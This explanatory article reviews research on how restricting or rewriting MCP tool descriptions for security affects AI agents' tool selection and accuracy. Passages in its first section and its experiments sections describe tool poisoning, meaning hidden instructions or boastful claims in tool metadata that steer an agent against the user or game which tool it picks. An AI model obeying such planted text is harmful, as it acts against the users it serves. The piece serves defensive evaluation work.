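# Measuring what AI agents lose when tool descriptions are restricted or rewritten for security

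## What a model reads about a tool, and how that text can be restricted

A large language model produces only text. To look up a price, send an email or change a booking, it needs a tool, a piece of code that an application runs on the model's behalf. An AI agent is a language model that uses such tools in a loop, picking one, reading the result and picking again until the task is done. Third parties write many of these tools, along with the short texts the model reads to work out what each tool is for. Attackers can hide instructions in those texts, so defenders cut, clean or replace them. Any of these changes can remove information the agent needs to choose the right tool or call it properly. A defence is hard to judge unless this loss is measured.

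Most of the evidence comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools on separate servers. Anyone can publish an MCP server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the standard in late 2024. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits when they announced the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

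### From the tool list to the call

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025.

The client, the part of the application that communicates with servers, sends each connected server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns one entry per tool. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), an entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters, their types and usually a short description of each. It may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations (hints about how the tool behaves). The application then copies the name, description and input schema of every available tool into the model's prompt, next to the user's question. The model picks `get_financial_statement`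 and writes a call with two arguments, the ticker "AAPL" and the statement type "quarterly_income_statement". The client sends that call to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the result is added to the prompt so that the model can write an answer.

A tool description written by a third party reaches the model alongside the developer's instructions. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds a special system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) from the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same arrangement for the GPT models, in which the definitions go into the system message and the developer pays for them as input on every request.

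A model does not see a tool's code when deciding whether to use it. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool as a tuple ⟨name, desc, schema, impl⟩, where impl is the implementation, and the model observes only M = ⟨name, desc, schema⟩. Given a user query q, the model selects the tool with the highest probability P(t | q, M), or the null choice ⊥, meaning no tool. Because this probability does not depend on impl, two tools with identical code can have very different chances of selection, and the model cannot tell from M whether a tool's code does what its description says.

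*Tool metadata* is everything the model is shown about a tool before calling it: the name, description, input schema, and annotations if the client passes them on. This metadata is usually sparse. Of the 1,856 MCP tools in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 use annotations and 234 use an output schema, and about 65% of the top-level descriptions state only the tool's basic function. Defenders who cut this text are therefore mostly cutting text that already has defects.

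### How the same text became an attack channel

The term *tool poisoning* comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the agent security company Invariant Labs posted on 1 April 2025. It means placing text in tool metadata that steers the model against the user's interest. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the code. The model receives the full description, while the user typically sees a shortened version or only the tool's name, so an instruction in the longer text reaches the model without the user noticing. Invariant Labs also noted that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, and that a description can alter how the agent uses another, trusted tool, so the attacker's own tool need never run.

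*Implicit* tool poisoning uses misleading or exaggerated claims, with no overt instruction, to make a tool look better or more relevant than it is. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two MCP servers that both retrieve code documentation. One has a description full of superlatives and rules encouraging its use for any coding task, and the model may choose it even when the user has asked for the other by name. It is hard to separate advertising from poisoning here, and a filter that looks for malicious instructions would find none.

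How often either kind of attack succeeds varies a good deal by model. Both reach the model through the text it reads about a tool, which is why many defences work on that text.

### One tool entry, restricted five ways

The following entry is an invented example for a parcel company's customer service agent. A second tool on the same server, `get_delivery`, looks up a delivery without changing it.

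```
name:          reschedule_delivery
description:   Moves a parcel delivery to a new date. Use it only
               after the customer has agreed to the date; to look
               up a delivery without changing it, call get_delivery.
               Write the date as yyyy-mm-dd. Do not repeat the call:
               each change charges the customer a fee.
input schema:  parcel_id (text, required)
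               new_date  (text, required)
```

The description contains four facts the model needs: the tool's purpose, when to use it, the date format and the side effects. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for roughly this content in their guides. Anthropic wants a description to explain what the tool does, when to use it, what it returns and what its parameters mean. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only what the model gets.

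*Truncating* cuts metadata at a fixed length. At 80 characters the description becomes:

```
Moves a parcel delivery to a new date. Use it only after the
customer has agreed
```

*Sanitizing* deletes or neutralizes characters, phrases or instructions and keeps the rest. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of tool poisoning on real MCP servers, proposes a layer that scans descriptions at registration and strips suspicious imperative language. A strict filter of that sort, one that deletes every sentence containing a command, leaves this:

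```
Moves a parcel delivery to a new date.
```

Three of the four sentences in the entry were commands, and all three were legitimate. Usage guidance and injected instructions have the same grammar, so a filter based on grammar removes both. A less strict filter would leave the entry intact but let more attacks through.

*Structuring* replaces free text with fixed fields or typed values:

```
name:          reschedule_delivery
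action:        update
object:        delivery
read-only:     no
destructive:   yes
repeatable:    no
input schema:  parcel_id (text, required)
               new_date  (date, yyyy-mm-dd, required)
```

The three yes-or-no fields imitate MCP's annotations, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Structuring helps most with the date, because a program can now check the format. It has no field for the customer's agreement or for the fee. It also still requires trusting the server's author, who can mark a tool read-only and have it delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol assumes the worst about tools without annotations, so for the large majority of the 1,856 tools in the sample, these fields would hold the same cautious defaults and would not help a model tell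 one tool from another.

*Rewriting* has a trusted model or program write new metadata to replace the third party's text. Ye and colleagues generate the new description from the tool's code, on the reasoning that attackers mostly leave the code alone and lie in the description. Applied to the invented entry, that might give:

```
Changes the delivery date of a parcel. Takes new_date as
yyyy-mm-dd. Adds a fee to the customer's account on each call.
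```

A description rewritten from the code keeps the fee but loses the rule about asking the customer first, because that rule is a company policy and isn't in the code. A rewriter working from the original description could keep the rule, but it could also carry over an attacker's claims.

The fifth option is *blocking*, where the client does not offer the tool to the model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) recommends a form of blocking that rejects any tool with fields outside a permitted list. Similarly, MCP already requires clients that connect over HTTP to drop any tool whose header settings break the rules, while the server's other tools stay available.

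| Version | Purpose | When to use it | Date format | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Truncated at 80 characters | kept | partly | lost | lost |
| Sanitized, all commands deleted | kept | lost | lost | lost |
| Structured | kept | lost | kept | partly |
| Rewritten from the code | kept | lost | kept | kept |
| Blocked | lost | lost | lost | lost |

The pattern depends on how the invented author wrote the tool's text. If the date format had been in the schema's text for `new_date`, truncating the main description would not have removed it. Real authors often put such details there. In the same sample of 1,856 tools, parameter descriptions contained more operational constraints than top-level descriptions, so a defence that strips parameter text may do more damage than one that shortens the main description. The guidance on when to use the tool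 is the most at risk of the four facts, because it is usually written as a command and has no counterpart in the code.

### How an agent fails when the text is damaged

The mildest-looking failure is *no call*, where the right tool exists but the model answers without it. Wang and colleagues call this a missed invocation and attribute it to a description too vague to raise the tool's probability above the selection threshold. That threshold is an idealization, since a language model generates its choice as text and doesn't compare an explicit score with a cut-off. *ToolFailBench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts tool-use failures by cause, separately labels skipping a necessary tool and calling a tool on a task that needs none, and vague text can produce either failure.

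In a *wrong tool* failure, the model calls a tool, but not the correct one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to descriptions so general or ambiguous that another tool outranks the correct one. In the parcel example, a customer asks when a package will arrive. Without the sentence pointing to `get_delivery`, the agent calls the tool that moves the delivery.

*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool calls, distinguishes two kinds of *wrong arguments*. A formatting error violates the schema, for example by leaving out a required field. A wrong parameter value has the correct type but is incorrect. Programs easily catch formatting errors, but wrong values can pass unnoticed. If a tool accepts any text as a date, for example, it will accept "03-04-2026", which could mean March 4 or April 3, and a parcel could arrive in the wrong month. Hasan and colleagues describe a scenario with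 a finance tool whose description mentioned "start" and "end" without naming them as parameters or giving a date format. The model used a broad `period` parameter instead and fetched several years of prices for a question about one month. It still answered, but slowly and at higher cost. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports a finer scheme of seven error types, which separates wrong argument values from wrong argument names and wrong types.

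The last failure, *extra steps*, often begins with a wrong argument. MCP servers can return an input error, such as a date in the wrong format, as a message the model can read, and the model then corrects the call and retries. The task succeeds, and the only sign of the error is an extra round, which usually just adds time and expense. But with `reschedule_delivery`, an agent that no longer sees the sentence on fees may repeat a call that already worked and charge the customer twice.

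### Counting the failures, and the accuracy cost

Four measures recur in the literature, though authors define them differently.

*Tool-selection accuracy* is the share of requests for which the model calls the right tool, or rightly calls none. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) computes it as the share of steps where the chosen tool matches the correct label. Measuring whether the model rightly calls no tool requires test requests that no tool should handle. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes tasks where tools help and tasks where they don't, and gives credit for a completed task only if the agent used a tool in the first case and refrained in the second.

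*Argument accuracy* is the share of calls to the right tool whose parameter values are all correct. Looser measures, such as checking only the tool name, can overstate how often a model's calls are correct. *MCP-Flow* (2025) uses three increasingly strict tests. On one of its test sets, its Qwen3-4B model scored 98.0% for the right tool name, 80.8% for the right parameter names and 68.6% for the right values.

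*Task success rate* is the share of whole tasks that end in the required result. *Attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

An example with invented numbers shows how these measures fit together. A tester runs 100 harmless requests, of which 80 need a tool and 20 don't. With the original metadata, the model calls the right tool 72 times and correctly calls none 18 times, for 90 correct choices. Of the 72 calls, 63 have fully correct arguments, and 76 of the 100 tasks succeed. The tester then restricts the metadata and repeats the same requests. The model now calls the right tool 64 times and still correctly calls none 18 times. Of the 64 calls, 48 have fully correct arguments, and 62 tasks succeed. In a separate run of 50 attack attempts, 20 succeed against the original metadata and 5 against the restricted metadata.

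| Measure | Original | Restricted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-selection accuracy | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Argument accuracy | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| Task success rate | 76% | 62% | 14 points |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 10% | 30 points |

The *accuracy cost* is accuracy with the original metadata minus accuracy with the restricted metadata, on the same tasks with no attack present. Here it is 8, 12.5 or 14 points, depending on the measure. It can be negative, since a rewritten description may be clearer than the original. Attacks are excluded because a poisoned entry can lower accuracy with the original metadata, and the defence would then get credit for repairing damage that users who aren't under attack never suffer.

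Argument accuracy is calculated only over calls to the right tool, which fell from 72 to 64. If the eight lost calls were the difficult ones, the remaining calls are easier and the measure understates the harm. Dividing by all 80 requests that needed a tool avoids this problem. Measured that way, fully correct calls fall from 78.75% to 60%, a loss of almost 19 points. None of the four measures captures extra steps either, unless the agent runs out of time or does something irreversible on the way. Testers have to count steps separately, as *OSWorld-MCP* does with an average per task.

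The measured loss from blocking a tool depends on how the tester scores the requests that needed it. If the tester keeps the blocked tool as the right answer, every one of those requests counts as a failure, unless another tool could do the same job. If the tester changes the right answer to calling no tool, the same agent scores well on those requests, and blocking appears to cause no loss.

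## Surveys of tool descriptions on public servers

How much accuracy an agent loses when a tool description is restricted depends on what the description originally contained. For example, a filter can't remove a date format that was never given. Two surveys from February 2026 examined descriptions of public MCP tools. One graded the descriptions against a rubric, the other compared them with the tools' code, and both found a lot missing or wrong.

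Both surveys count *description smells*, recurring defects in tool descriptions such as an unstated purpose or an unexplained parameter. The term comes from software engineering, where a "code smell" is a weakness in a working program that may cause trouble later. A tool description can also have several smells and still work.

### Grading descriptions against a rubric

Hasan and colleagues posted their survey in February 2026 and revised it in May. The February version covers 856 tools on 103 servers. They searched Google Scholar for studies that had evaluated MCP servers and took their sample from the four that used real servers and published their code. Organisations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintain 23 of the servers, and the open-source community maintains the other 80. The team wrote a small client that sends each server the same `tools/list` request an agent's client would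 send, so they graded the text a model would see.

The researchers drew the rubric's six components from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources. They found the other sources, mostly tutorials, blog posts and forum threads, with OpenAI's Deep Research tool.

| Component | What the rubric asks for | Smell | Share of tools | Sources asking for it (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | what the tool does | unclear purpose | 56.0% | 9 |
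| Guidelines | when and how to use it | missing usage guidelines | 89.3% | 4 |
| Limitations | where it fails or stops | unstated limitations | 89.8% | 2 |
| Parameter explanation | what each input means | opaque parameters | 84.3% | 8 |
| Length and completeness | at least three or four sentences | underspecified or incomplete | 79.1% | 3 |
| Examples | examples that support the prose | exemplar issues | 77.9% | 3 |

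Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B) each scored every component of every description from 1 to 5. A description has a smell if the mean of the three scores for a component is below 3, so one point from one model can change the classification. An Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, a mean of about 2.7, so it is among the 56% with an unclear purpose.

The survey found that 97.1% of its 856 tools have at least one smell, meaning that the description fails at least one of five checks. Of the 856 tools, 376 state their purpose clearly enough. Only 89 of those also give adequate usage guidelines, 64 of the 89 also state their limitations, 26 of the 64 also explain their parameters, and 25 of the 26 also pass the check on examples. Most descriptions will fail a rubric that requires them to pass all five checks, so the share that fails each check is more informative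 than the total.

The scoring behind each smell's share is also strict. A description that leaves its parameters to be explained in the input schema scores 1 out of 5 for parameter explanation, even though the model also reads the schema. A description of one or two sentences scores 2 for length, however simple the tool is. The most common smell is unstated limitations, although fewer sources asked for limitations than for any other component.

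The result for the examples component is odder. By the rubric's wording, a description without examples should get full marks if its prose is sufficient, yet 77.9% of tools failed this component. The models may have treated missing examples as a fault or judged the prose insufficient. They also agreed least on this component.

Hasan and colleagues validated the scanner only by measuring agreement between its three models, and did not check the models' grades against human ones. They used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. It was between 0.76 and 0.90 for five components, a range researchers usually call good, and 0.62 for examples. The team argues that models should judge the descriptions because models read them. That's reasonable up to a point, but grading a description is a different task from using it. One of the survey's examples of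 a poor description is for a tool called `read_mail`: "Retrieves the content of a specific email." A model could mark that down for brevity and still call the tool correctly every time someone asks for an email.

Official and community servers did not differ significantly on any component. The smallest p-value was 0.17, and after correction for six tests all of them were 1.0. This is decent evidence that official servers aren't dramatically better, but only weak evidence that the two groups are equally bad, because a test with 23 official servers could easily miss a modest difference. PayPal's own invoice tool, for example, had a four-word description. Exempting official servers from a filter because their authors are known probably doesn't preserve much useful text.

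### Comparing descriptions with code

Wang and colleagues studied a far larger and older collection of 10,831 servers, gathered from GitHub and four MCP marketplaces by 27 March 2025, about four months after Anthropic released the protocol. They did not run the servers. A program parsed each server's source code, looked for the patterns developers use to register a tool, and paired each tool's description with the code that implements it.

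GPT-4o mini then read the pairs one at a time and listed the problems it found. It put each problem in an existing category if one was similar, and otherwise created a new category. The researchers mapped the categories by hand onto quality standards from the literature on software documentation. This produced 18 smells in four groups.

| Group | Smells and counts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | wrong parameter meaning 3,449; unclear boundaries 1,137; undeclared behaviour 931; non-existent behaviour 572; wrong parameter type 203; inconsistent behaviour 72 |
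| Functionality | repeated tool name 7,894; confusing description of function 3,572; no trigger conditions 2,972; confusing trigger conditions 1,583 |
| Completeness | no description of return values 3,093; no description of a parameter 1,285; missing side effects 773; no parameter type 14 |
| Conciseness | irrelevant details 2,904; overused technical terms 467; useless qualifiers 324; repeated description of function 154 |

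This survey adds the accuracy group. Comparing a description with the tool's code can catch a well-written description of something the tool doesn't do, which a rubric applied to the text alone can't. A wrong parameter meaning is also more serious than most defects in the rubric, because it misleads the model, while a missing explanation only leaves the model to guess.

The counts are hard to turn into shares because it is unclear whether they refer to servers or tools. Wang and colleagues report 7,894 "cases" of repeated names as about 73% of the corpus, which is the count divided by the number of servers, but elsewhere they describe a count as a number of tools. Their breakdown by programming language also classes 2,436 of the servers as "Invalid". If those servers yielded no tools and the counts refer to servers, then 94% of the remaining 8,395 servers have repeated names. If the counts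 refer to tools, the share is much smaller.

*How* much smaller depends on the number of tools per server, which the next survey helps to estimate.

### Tool counts, schemas and name collisions

Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) surveys running servers. Its researchers sampled one public registry, added popular entries from a second by hand, and launched every server. After they dropped the ones that were empty, failed to start or duplicated another server's features, 1,470 remained. Most of these offer four tools or fewer, but the largest offers 256 and the next ten offer more than 100 each. OpenAI suggests giving a model fewer than 20 functions at a time. Each of these large servers far exceeds that number, so a model has to rely heavily on descriptions to tell its tools apart.

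The survey's schema measurements cover 12,643 tools, or about 8.6 per server. At that rate, Wang and colleagues' 8,395 usable servers would hold about 72,000 tools. Their 3,449 wrong parameter meanings would affect about 5% of tools, compared with 32% if the unit is the server. The 7,894 repeated names would be 11% of tools. These estimates are rough because the two collections differ in date and source, but the percentages depend heavily on whether they are calculated per tool or per server.

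A later survey, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), found that 9.93% of tools had a description that misrepresented the code, and 35.00% of the 2,214 servers had at least one such tool. These tools were concentrated in a fairly small group of servers, probably because developers reuse templates and habits across a server. The per-tool figure is usually more useful for estimating accuracy loss, since a model calls one tool at a time.

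Counts of name collisions vary even more between surveys. Microsoft found 775 tools that share a name with another tool, roughly 6% of its total. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Microsoft's count probably differs from Wang and colleagues' partly because Microsoft removed duplicate servers, which share tool names. A shared name matters only when a user connects both servers at once. Some clients, such as Claude Code, then add a prefix to each name, while OpenAI's Agents SDK raises an error.

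Tools with similar but not identical names get no such help. Microsoft lists over twenty tools for searching the web, including `websearch`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `web_search_agent`. If several of these were connected, a defence that removed descriptions but kept names would leave a model with very little basis for choosing between them.

The survey also measured how deeply input schemas are nested. At a depth of 1, parameters have only names, and at a depth of 2, they also have a type or a description. The median was 2 and the maximum was 20. So the typical tool annotates its parameters in the schema, information that Hasan and colleagues' rubric gives no credit for. However, the measurement doesn't separate types from descriptions, and a schema that only marks `new_date` as text doesn't specify the date format.

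Retrying after a bad call depends on the server reporting the error clearly. Microsoft also found that, of 5,983 tool results with no error flag, GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 as errors. Some of the messages were useless, such as one from an academic search tool that advised retrying "with 0 or fewer IDs". A model wrote the test calls and many servers require a login, so ordinary use may produce fewer errors. Still, if a filter removes a parameter's format from a tool description, the agent can't count on the server to supply it.

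### How long the descriptions are

None of these surveys reports description lengths in characters or tokens, which would help in choosing a cut-off for truncation. The closest measure is Hasan and colleagues' length component, which gives two or three sentences the passing score of 3. On that component, 79.1% of tools scored below 3. The three judges also considered completeness, so the score doesn't measure length alone, but it suggests that most descriptions are one or two sentences long.

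Other tool descriptions are so long that the tools fail. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 pieces of user feedback on connecting MCP tools and lists this problem first. Users also complained of system prompts of about 11,700 tokens, of which MCP instructions made up 40%. Description lengths therefore seem very skewed, and a length limit would leave most descriptions unchanged and cut a few heavily. Those few may include both the best-documented tools and the ones where an attacker has hidden a paragraph of instructions.

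### How far the rubric decides the result

SpiderRating's *98% of MCP Tools Don't Tell AI Agents When to Use Them* provides a third count of missing content, but it is a much weaker source. It covers 78,849 tools from 15,923 MCP servers and skills (packaged instructions for agents). SpiderRating runs a scoring service for such tools, so it has an interest in bad results, and its scanner only checks whether each of five signals is present. The count is useful here because it addresses nearly the same questions with a different measure.

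| Defect | Hasan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | SpiderRating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose unclear | 56% | 33% | 32% |
| No adequate guidance on when to use the tool | 89% | up to 42% | 98% |
| Parameters not explained | 84% | 12% | 97% |

The middle column divides Wang and colleagues' counts by all 10,831 servers, so its figures are uncertain. Its second row adds missing and confusing trigger conditions together, and some descriptions may have both problems. Even so, the surveys' results differ too much for sampling to explain. The parameter figures range from 12% to 97% mostly because the surveys differ in what they accept as an explanation. SpiderRating requires documentation beyond the schema, Hasan and colleagues require it in the description, and Wang and colleagues' category covers parameters with no description. For purpose, SpiderRating checks only for an action verb, and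 32% of tools still lack one.

In the two surveys that look only at the text of descriptions, tool authors usually say something about what a tool does but seldom say when to use it. Similarly, most of the main descriptions in the previous section's sample of 1,856 tools stated only the basic function.

A random sample of 856 tools would put a share within three or four points of the truth, even though *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. But Hasan and colleagues' sample of 856 isn't random. It comes from servers that other researchers had picked for benchmarks, and those have to work, so they may well be better than average. Both surveys' findings may also have changed by late 2026, since Wang and colleagues' collection dates from March 2025 and Hasan and colleagues'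 from August 2025.

A survey of text cannot show whether the defects cause failures. Both teams also ran experiments, which show that better descriptions change which tool a model picks and how often it finishes a task, but the effects are uneven. When Hasan and colleagues filled in the missing components, task success rose by a median of 5.85 points but fell in about a sixth of the combinations of model and task domain.

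### Cutting and rewriting text that is already poor

If most tool descriptions contain little information, most restrictions will remove little. Among the 202 tools that Hasan and colleagues used in their experiments, the median score for usage guidelines was 1 out of 5, which means no guidance. A filter that deletes suspicious commands can remove little usage guidance from such descriptions. A limit of a few hundred characters would probably not affect most of the descriptions that were rated too short.

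The loss would then fall on a minority of tools, and an average can hide it. In an invented example, 10 tools in 100 carry usage guidance, and a filter lowers accuracy on requests for those tools from 90% to 50% and changes nothing else. If all tools are requested equally often, average accuracy falls by 4 points, which many defenders would accept, but accuracy for the ten tools with guidance falls by 40. A tester who draws 20 different tools at random from the 100 has just under a one in ten chance of drawing none of those ten, and would then measure no loss.

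That example assumes that a filter leaves bare descriptions alone, but a crude filter won't. Another of Hasan and colleagues' examples of poor text, for a tool that looks up places on a map, reads "Get detailed information about a specific place." Because that sentence is grammatically a command, a filter that deletes every sentence containing a command would delete the whole description. It would keep the equally thin text of `read_mail` because that begins with "Retrieves". Tool authors very often open with an imperative verb, so how much of a short description strict sanitizing removes could depend on phrasing that has nothing to do with security.

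Rewriting tool descriptions could improve agents' accuracy more than cutting them could reduce it. A program that writes new descriptions from the code can correct a wrong parameter meaning and add missing return values and side effects. Wang and colleagues' counts suggest that thousands of tools or servers need such changes, and for those, rewriting could improve accuracy. A program that works only from the old description will tidy the wording but keep the mistake. Missing guidance on when to use a tool is one of the most widespread gaps in the surveys, and neither kind of program can do much about it unless the guidance follows from what the code does. Often the guidance depends instead on the user's other tools, or on a policy like the parcel company's rule about asking the customer first.

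These findings apply to public servers, and Hasan and colleagues note that their sample may underrepresent private deployments inside companies. A company that has written careful descriptions of its own tools, with rules about when to use each one, has much more text to lose, so accuracy losses measured on public tools would understate a filter's effect on its agents.

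## Experiments on how wording changes which tool is chosen

After their survey, Wang and colleagues tested whether the defects they had counted change which tool a model chooses. They had a language model write several descriptions for each of ten types of MCP server, such as file operations and data processing, based on the server's code. Each description did well or badly on one of the survey's four qualities, and the researchers tried to hold the other three constant. All versions of a server ran identical code.

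The researchers replaced tool names with random identifiers, so that the model couldn't pick the right tool from a name like `read_file`, and started a new session for every request. They generated 100 requests per server type, spread over ten levels of detail. Their example for level 1 is "Read file." At level 10, the user gives the full path, mentions a production problem and lists the settings to check. The researchers ran all 1,000 requests on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

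| Quality | Picked when done well | Picked when done badly | Gap in points, all requests | Gap, levels 1–3 | Gap, levels 4–7 | Gap, levels 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 17.8% | 6.2% | 11.6 | 14.2 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 15.9% | 7.1% | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Completeness | 14.3% | 8.4% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 10.6% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

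Functionality, meaning a clear purpose and clear conditions for use, matters most when the request is short, probably because a request like "Read file." gives the model little else to match. As requests get more detailed, the gap for functionality shrinks, the gap for completeness more than doubles, and accuracy becomes the most important by a small margin. Wang and colleagues report the conciseness result as significant at the 5% level, but it is probably noise, since an ordinary chi-squared test on 106 and 91 selections out of 1,000 gives a p-value of about 0.26.

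Even a tool with a clear purpose got only 17.8% of the calls, probably because the versions were competing with each other. The eight rates in the table add up to 89.4%, which is roughly what we would expect if the model chose among eight versions of the same tool and made no call about one time in ten. Wang and colleagues don't state how many versions the model saw at once, so this is a guess. If it's right, each version would get 12.5% of the calls by chance, and picking a badly described one was not a mistake, because it ran the same code as the others.

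The accuracy result is also less reassuring than it sounds. Models can't check a description against the code, so they presumably chose tools with false descriptions less often because those descriptions matched the requests less well. An attacker would write a false description that matches the requests better.

### One improved server against four others

Wang and colleagues then ran a test with real servers. They collected ten groups of five servers that do the same job, in areas such as finance, calendars and databases, and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. GPT-4o mini picked the improved server 72% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The figure ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems, and fell from 78% on the vaguest requests to 68% on the most detailed.

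Wang and colleagues don't report the share that the same servers had before the rewrite, and the 20% is a different figure. If they chose the ten servers at random, the earlier share would be near 20% on average, and an increase to 72% is too large to be due to chance. They also kept the new descriptions close to the old ones in length, so length alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

### Edits that add nothing about the tool

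The improved servers gave the model more information, but most of the edits that Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* did not. They took cases with one request and the one tool needed for it from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models call functions. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description to each case and ran every pair in both orders. A version scored a point when the model called it with correct arguments and made no incorrect call to it. They also recorded how often the model used at least one of the two versions correctly.

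The table gives results for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1, edited against original | GPT-4.1, either version | Qwen2.5-7B, edited against original | Qwen2.5-7B, either version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be the most effective function and asks to be called whenever possible | 78.3% to 10.5% | 78.9% | 66.9% to 8.5% | 75.4% |
| Claims to be actively maintained | 79.7% to 18.6% | 78.7% | 47.7% to 27.1% | 74.8% |
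| Adds a usage example | 47.3% to 41.9% | 80.4% | 46.7% to 29.3% | 76.0% |
| "Developed by Google" | 66.7% to 46.5% | 78.9% | 37.4% to 37.6% | 75.0% |
| Claims 100,000 users | 57.9% to 45.0% | 79.1% | 38.2% to 37.8% | 76.0% |

Adding one boastful sentence to a tool's description made both models use the tool more than seven times as often, and combining several edits made them use it more than eleven times as often. Across ten models, usage was 81.8% for the tool with the boast and 7.3% for the one without it. Making the tone more professional or more casual had almost no effect. The peer-reviewed version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extends the comparison to 17 models.

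GPT-4.1 often called both versions of a tool. When one description included "Developed by Google", it did so in about 34% of cases. Calling both is harmless for a lookup but not for a tool that charges a fee.

### Share of calls and accuracy

In the same table, adding a boast to one description changed which tool the models used but barely changed how often they used at least one version correctly. GPT-4.1 did so in 81.0% of cases with two identical descriptions and in 78.9% with the most effective boast. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures are 76.7% and 75.4%.

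*Selection share* is how often the model picks a particular tool. When only one tool on the list can do the job, its share equals the tool-selection accuracy on requests that need it. When every tool can do the job, as in Faghih and colleagues' experiments, calls can move between tools without changing accuracy. A filter that deleted the boast from a tool's description would cut GPT-4.1's use of that tool from 78% to roughly 47%, the average across the two list positions when descriptions are identical, with no loss to the user.

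Shares among equivalent tools are uneven even when nobody has tampered with the text. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable web services, with 100 requests per group, and rotated the list so that each service came first once per request. They measured unevenness with the total variation distance

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of equivalent tools and Pᵢ is the share of tool i. It gives the fraction of calls that would have to move to make all shares equal. Their models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37. A group in which one tool of five takes 72% of the calls, as Wang and colleagues' improved servers did on average, has a δ of at least 0.52. Blankenstein and colleagues treat a high δ as unfair to the providers who lose out, and it can also hurt users if the favoured service is slow or expensive. It isn't a count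 of wrong choices.

So Wang and colleagues' gaps, and their 72%, shouldn't be used to estimate how much accuracy agents lose. If a filter undid the rewrite and the improved server fell back to 20%, the developer would lose most of the server's traffic. The agent would lose accuracy only to the extent that the other four servers do the job worse or the model stops calling any of them, and the experiment measured neither.

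### Newer models

Two studies from 2026 found that these effects persist in newer models. *Advertising to Agents* (Haochuan Wang, May 2026) tested praise that contains no checkable claim, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Wang gave GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini pairs of tools with the same function and made them call one. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of calls by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Wang had fixed the analysis in advance and held back three subject areas for a single final run, in which the gains were 35 and 31 points. In an earlier, looser experiment, praise also raised the tool's share in all five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3, and affected Claude least.

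In that study, a single superlative raised a tool's share by 31 points with nano, and a checkable specification ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km") raised it by 28. A tester who deleted either one and measured only share would see nearly the same drop and couldn't tell whether the deletion had removed a fact.

Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They offered two, three or five tools that differed in one field only, either the server name, the tool name, the description or the input schema. To separate the effect of the field from the effect of list position they fitted a conditional logit model,

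Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

where xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the fuller or more common version of the field and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that version, and γᵢ is the effect of standing at position i.

Descriptions that explained parameters or return values gained calls in 21 of 30 combinations of model and task and didn't clearly lose calls in any. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result for completeness. Changes to the schema had larger effects. The median β among the statistically clear effects was 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. In a test with two email tools, renaming the parameter `to` as `recipient_id` cut the renamed tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a request for an internal identifier the user hasn't supplied. The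 drop disappeared when both tools had the same short text explaining each field, so a sanitizer that deletes parameter text would bring it back.

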